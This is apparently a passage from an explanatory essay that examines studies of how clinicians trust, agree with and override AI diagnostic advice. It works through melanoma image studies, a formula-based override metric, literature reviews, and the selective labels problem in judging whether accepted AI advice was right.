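| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Trust in high-confidence diagnoses (1–10) | – | 6.74 | 6.95 |
| Trust in low-confidence diagnoses (1–10) | – | 6.67 | 6.96 |

The researchers report that explanations raised trust by 17.5%, but the average ratings in the table rose by about 0.2 points, or 3.5%. The 17.5% seems to be an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases. If a clinician's rating rises from 2 to 4 on one image and falls from 4 to 2 on another, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, although her average rating is still 3.

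Everyone saw the explanations last, so part of the increase may come from growing familiarity with the AI or the images. Ruling this out would have required a group that saw the AI's diagnoses twice without explanations.

The explanations also told clinicians whether the AI had found "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" of each feature. Yet clinicians trusted high-confidence and low-confidence diagnoses almost equally. This doesn't necessarily mean their trust was poorly calibrated, because the labels were a poor guide to the AI's confidence in its diagnosis. The AI diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two suspicious features, but the researchers counted it as confident if it had strong evidence of any one feature. It could therefore count as confident even when it was certain of one suspicious feature but unsure about the second, which would decide the diagnosis. We would need to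 know how much more often the high-confidence diagnoses were right to judge whether clinicians should have trusted them more.

Trust depended much more on whether the clinician agreed with the AI. Ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they didn't. When they agreed on a melanoma diagnosis, trust was also somewhat higher if the AI gave the same reasons the clinician had given when working alone. Clinicians seem to have trusted the AI because its diagnoses and reasons matched their own. This is sensible if they are usually right, but it gives them no warning when they and the AI make the same mistake.

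The small rise in accuracy with explanations and the rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses could both easily be due to chance. The AI was right about 81% of the time, so the table implies that agreement with right diagnoses rose from roughly 80% to 82%. The gap between agreement with right and wrong diagnoses therefore shrank from about 17 percentage points to 14. Trust and agreement both rose, unlike in the strep throat study, but there is no sign that Chanda and colleagues' explanations helped clinicians choose when to agree.

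### An override rate without clinicians

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger effect, with a new framework reducing clinicians' override rate from 87.6% to 33.3%. However, no clinician took part in the study. The researchers applied a formula to the records of 6,689 patients with heart and circulatory disease who were admitted to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and counted an override whenever the result fell below a threshold.

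They had a language model, Qwen 2.5, produce a diagnosis for each case and rate both its own confidence and the transparency of its reasoning. The formula then combined three scores:

$$S = w_c \times \text{confidence} + w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_l \times \text{length}$$

Similarity measures how close the model's diagnosis is in meaning to the one in the patient's record. The length score is 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for any other. The weights and the threshold depend on the model's rating of how transparent its own reasoning is. For example, a diagnosis could have a confidence score of 0.8, the lowest permitted similarity of 0.1, and a length score of 1.

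| Model's rating of its own transparency | Combined score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.63 | 0.55 | Accepted |
| Moderate | 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.61 | 0.65 | Overridden |
| Low | 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.47 | 0.70 | Overridden |

The formula accepts a diagnosis that barely resembles the recorded one if the model rates its own reasoning as highly transparent. It also builds in much of what the study presents as a finding about clinicians. Yu and colleagues report that the override rate fell from 99.3% for diagnoses with 70–79% confidence to 1.7% for those with 90–99%, and that overrides were rarer when transparency was higher. Because confidence adds to the score and higher transparency lowers the threshold, the formula would tend to produce both patterns even if no clinician behaved that way.

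The override rate fell from 87.6% to 33.3% because the researchers adjusted the formula and refined the model. A threshold of zero would have reduced the rate to 0% without making any doctor trust the AI more. The researchers say they chose thresholds to reject wrong diagnoses without rejecting too many right ones, but their override rates count both kinds of rejection together. A hospital also couldn't use this formula for a new patient, because calculating similarity requires the diagnosis that the doctor is still trying to make.

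Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula's decisions with those of physicians in real time. Their results so far describe a rule for filtering a model's answers and provide no evidence about trust or reliance.

### How well clinicians recognise wrong advice

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals used an AI. They conclude that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones.

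Only 13 of the 45 studies reported results separately for right and wrong advice. Wrong advice usually made clinicians less accurate, but they could sometimes recognise it. In two studies they agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and in others they rated wrong advice as less useful or felt less sure of their decisions after seeing it. This fits the limited ability to tell right advice from wrong that Berger and colleagues found in their ten datasets.

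Experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less and accepted its recommendations less often than junior colleagues did, although some studies found no difference. In two studies, experienced clinicians were also less likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues point out that trust may be roughly appropriate across groups, since the clinicians with the least to gain from AI trust it least. But this group pattern doesn't help an individual doctor decide which recommendations to reject.

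Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians' decisions worse when the AI was wrong. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after reading an explanation of wrong advice.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time. None gave clinicians feedback on how well they were doing with the AI, although the experiments with dots and bets suggest people need such feedback to learn when to trust it.

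Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported favourable results by their own measures. Fifty-seven studies measured trust as an outcome. Of these, 41 asked people to rate their trust, 17 observed their behaviour, and only 6 used a measure of calibration, such as how often trust was appropriate. Strong and colleagues warn against treating higher reported trust as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately.

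Clinicians may also reject advice that would help. Jackson and colleagues cite two hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgment, and patients' outcomes did not change. One was in a randomised trial on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children. Whether the clinicians were wrong depends on what would have happened if they had followed the advice.

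### Outcomes that nobody sees

A hospital usually learns the result of the decision it made, but not of the one it rejected. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes, or labels, exist only for the cases that earlier decisions selected. These missing outcomes make acceptance and override rates much harder to interpret than in a laboratory, where the researchers know every right answer.

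Suppose an AI advises doctors on whether to biopsy suspicious moles. Over a year it advises on 1,000 patients, and the doctors override it 50 times (5%).

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Patients | Melanomas found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | 190 | 95 |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | 10 | Unknown |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | 40 | 4 |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | 760 | Unknown |

The hospital can't tell from the low override rate how well the AI is doing. The largest group is the 760 patients who had no biopsy because the doctor and the AI agreed, and nobody knows which of them had melanoma. The hospital's log would be the same whether 4 of them did or 76. If 4 did, accepting the advice was right 99.5% of the time, and the AI would have caught 92% of all melanomas, leaving aside the 10 patients in the second row. If 76 did, those figures would be 90% and 54%.

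The hospital can't reliably estimate the missing number from the 40 patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy against the AI's advice. Of these, 10% had melanoma, and the same rate among the other 760 would mean 76 cases. But the doctors picked those 40 because their moles looked worrying, so the rate among the other 760 is probably lower. To work out how much lower, the hospital would need to know how good the doctors are at spotting the AI's mistakes, which is what it was trying to find out.

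Greater trust makes the problem worse, because an AI's record looks better the more often doctors accept its advice to do nothing. If the doctors had never overridden advice against a biopsy, they would not have found the four melanomas in the third row, and the hospital would have known of no cancer that the AI had missed.

Even when the hospital sees an outcome, the decision may have changed it. If a doctor gives antibiotics because the AI diagnosed pneumonia, and the patient gets better, the recovery doesn't prove the diagnosis was right, because the patient might have had a viral infection that cleared up without treatment.

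Companies face the same difficulty. Zara knows what each item earned at the price its manager chose, but not what it would have earned at the price the software recommended. If a Tapestry store receives 10 handbags and sells them all, the company can't tell whether the store would have sold 15 if it had received more.

Laboratory studies can have the same problem because of the cases they use. Chanda and colleagues used only images of lesions that a biopsy had confirmed as melanoma or harmless. The biopsies provided reliable diagnoses, but doctors mostly take biopsies of moles that look suspicious, so the harmless moles in the study were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones. Clinicians may agree with the AI more or less often on these images than on the moles they see every day.

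### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The hospital could have experts examine photographs from a random sample of patients, without telling the experts what the AI recommended or what the doctor decided. A sample of a fifth of the 760 patients would contain about 15 melanomas if the AI and the doctors had missed 76, but only about one if they had missed 4. The sample has to include cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed, because reviewing only the disagreements would leave out all 760 of these patients.

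Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly suspected melanoma in 5% of harmless moles, they would flag seven or eight healthy patients in this sample even if it contained only one cancer. The hospital could offer everyone they flagged a biopsy, which would settle most of these cases and might save some lives. The hospital would still miss any melanoma that the reviewers also thought harmless.

A hospital could instead check its own records and a cancer registry two years later to count how many of the 760 patients had been diagnosed with melanoma. This doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a photograph, but it is slow, and some patients will have moved away or never had the mole checked again. A melanoma that doctors find after two years may also have developed since the first visit, in which case the original advice was right.

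To test instead whether using the AI does more good than harm, the hospital can randomly choose which patients' doctors see its advice. Suppose doctors without the advice take 260 biopsies in another 1,000 patients and find 105 melanomas, while doctors with it take 230 biopsies in the same number of patients and find 99. The difference suggests that doctors with the AI missed about six more cancers but spared 30 patients a biopsy. But with groups of this size, chance alone would often produce a difference of 14 melanomas, so the hospital would need far more patients to be sure. Even then, it would learn the average effect of the advice, not which accepted recommendations were mistakes.

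A company can also experiment with the overrides themselves. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments that varied whether a company carried out the price changes its managers wanted to make. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. By comparing products whose price changes were carried out with similar products whose changes were blocked, the company can find out what overrides are worth on average, which it can't do from an ordinary log. A retailer can reverse a bad price the following week, but a patient could die if a hospital blocked her doctor's decision to order a biopsy. For medical advice of this kind, blinded review and follow-up are safer ways to learn whether the doctor or the AI was right.
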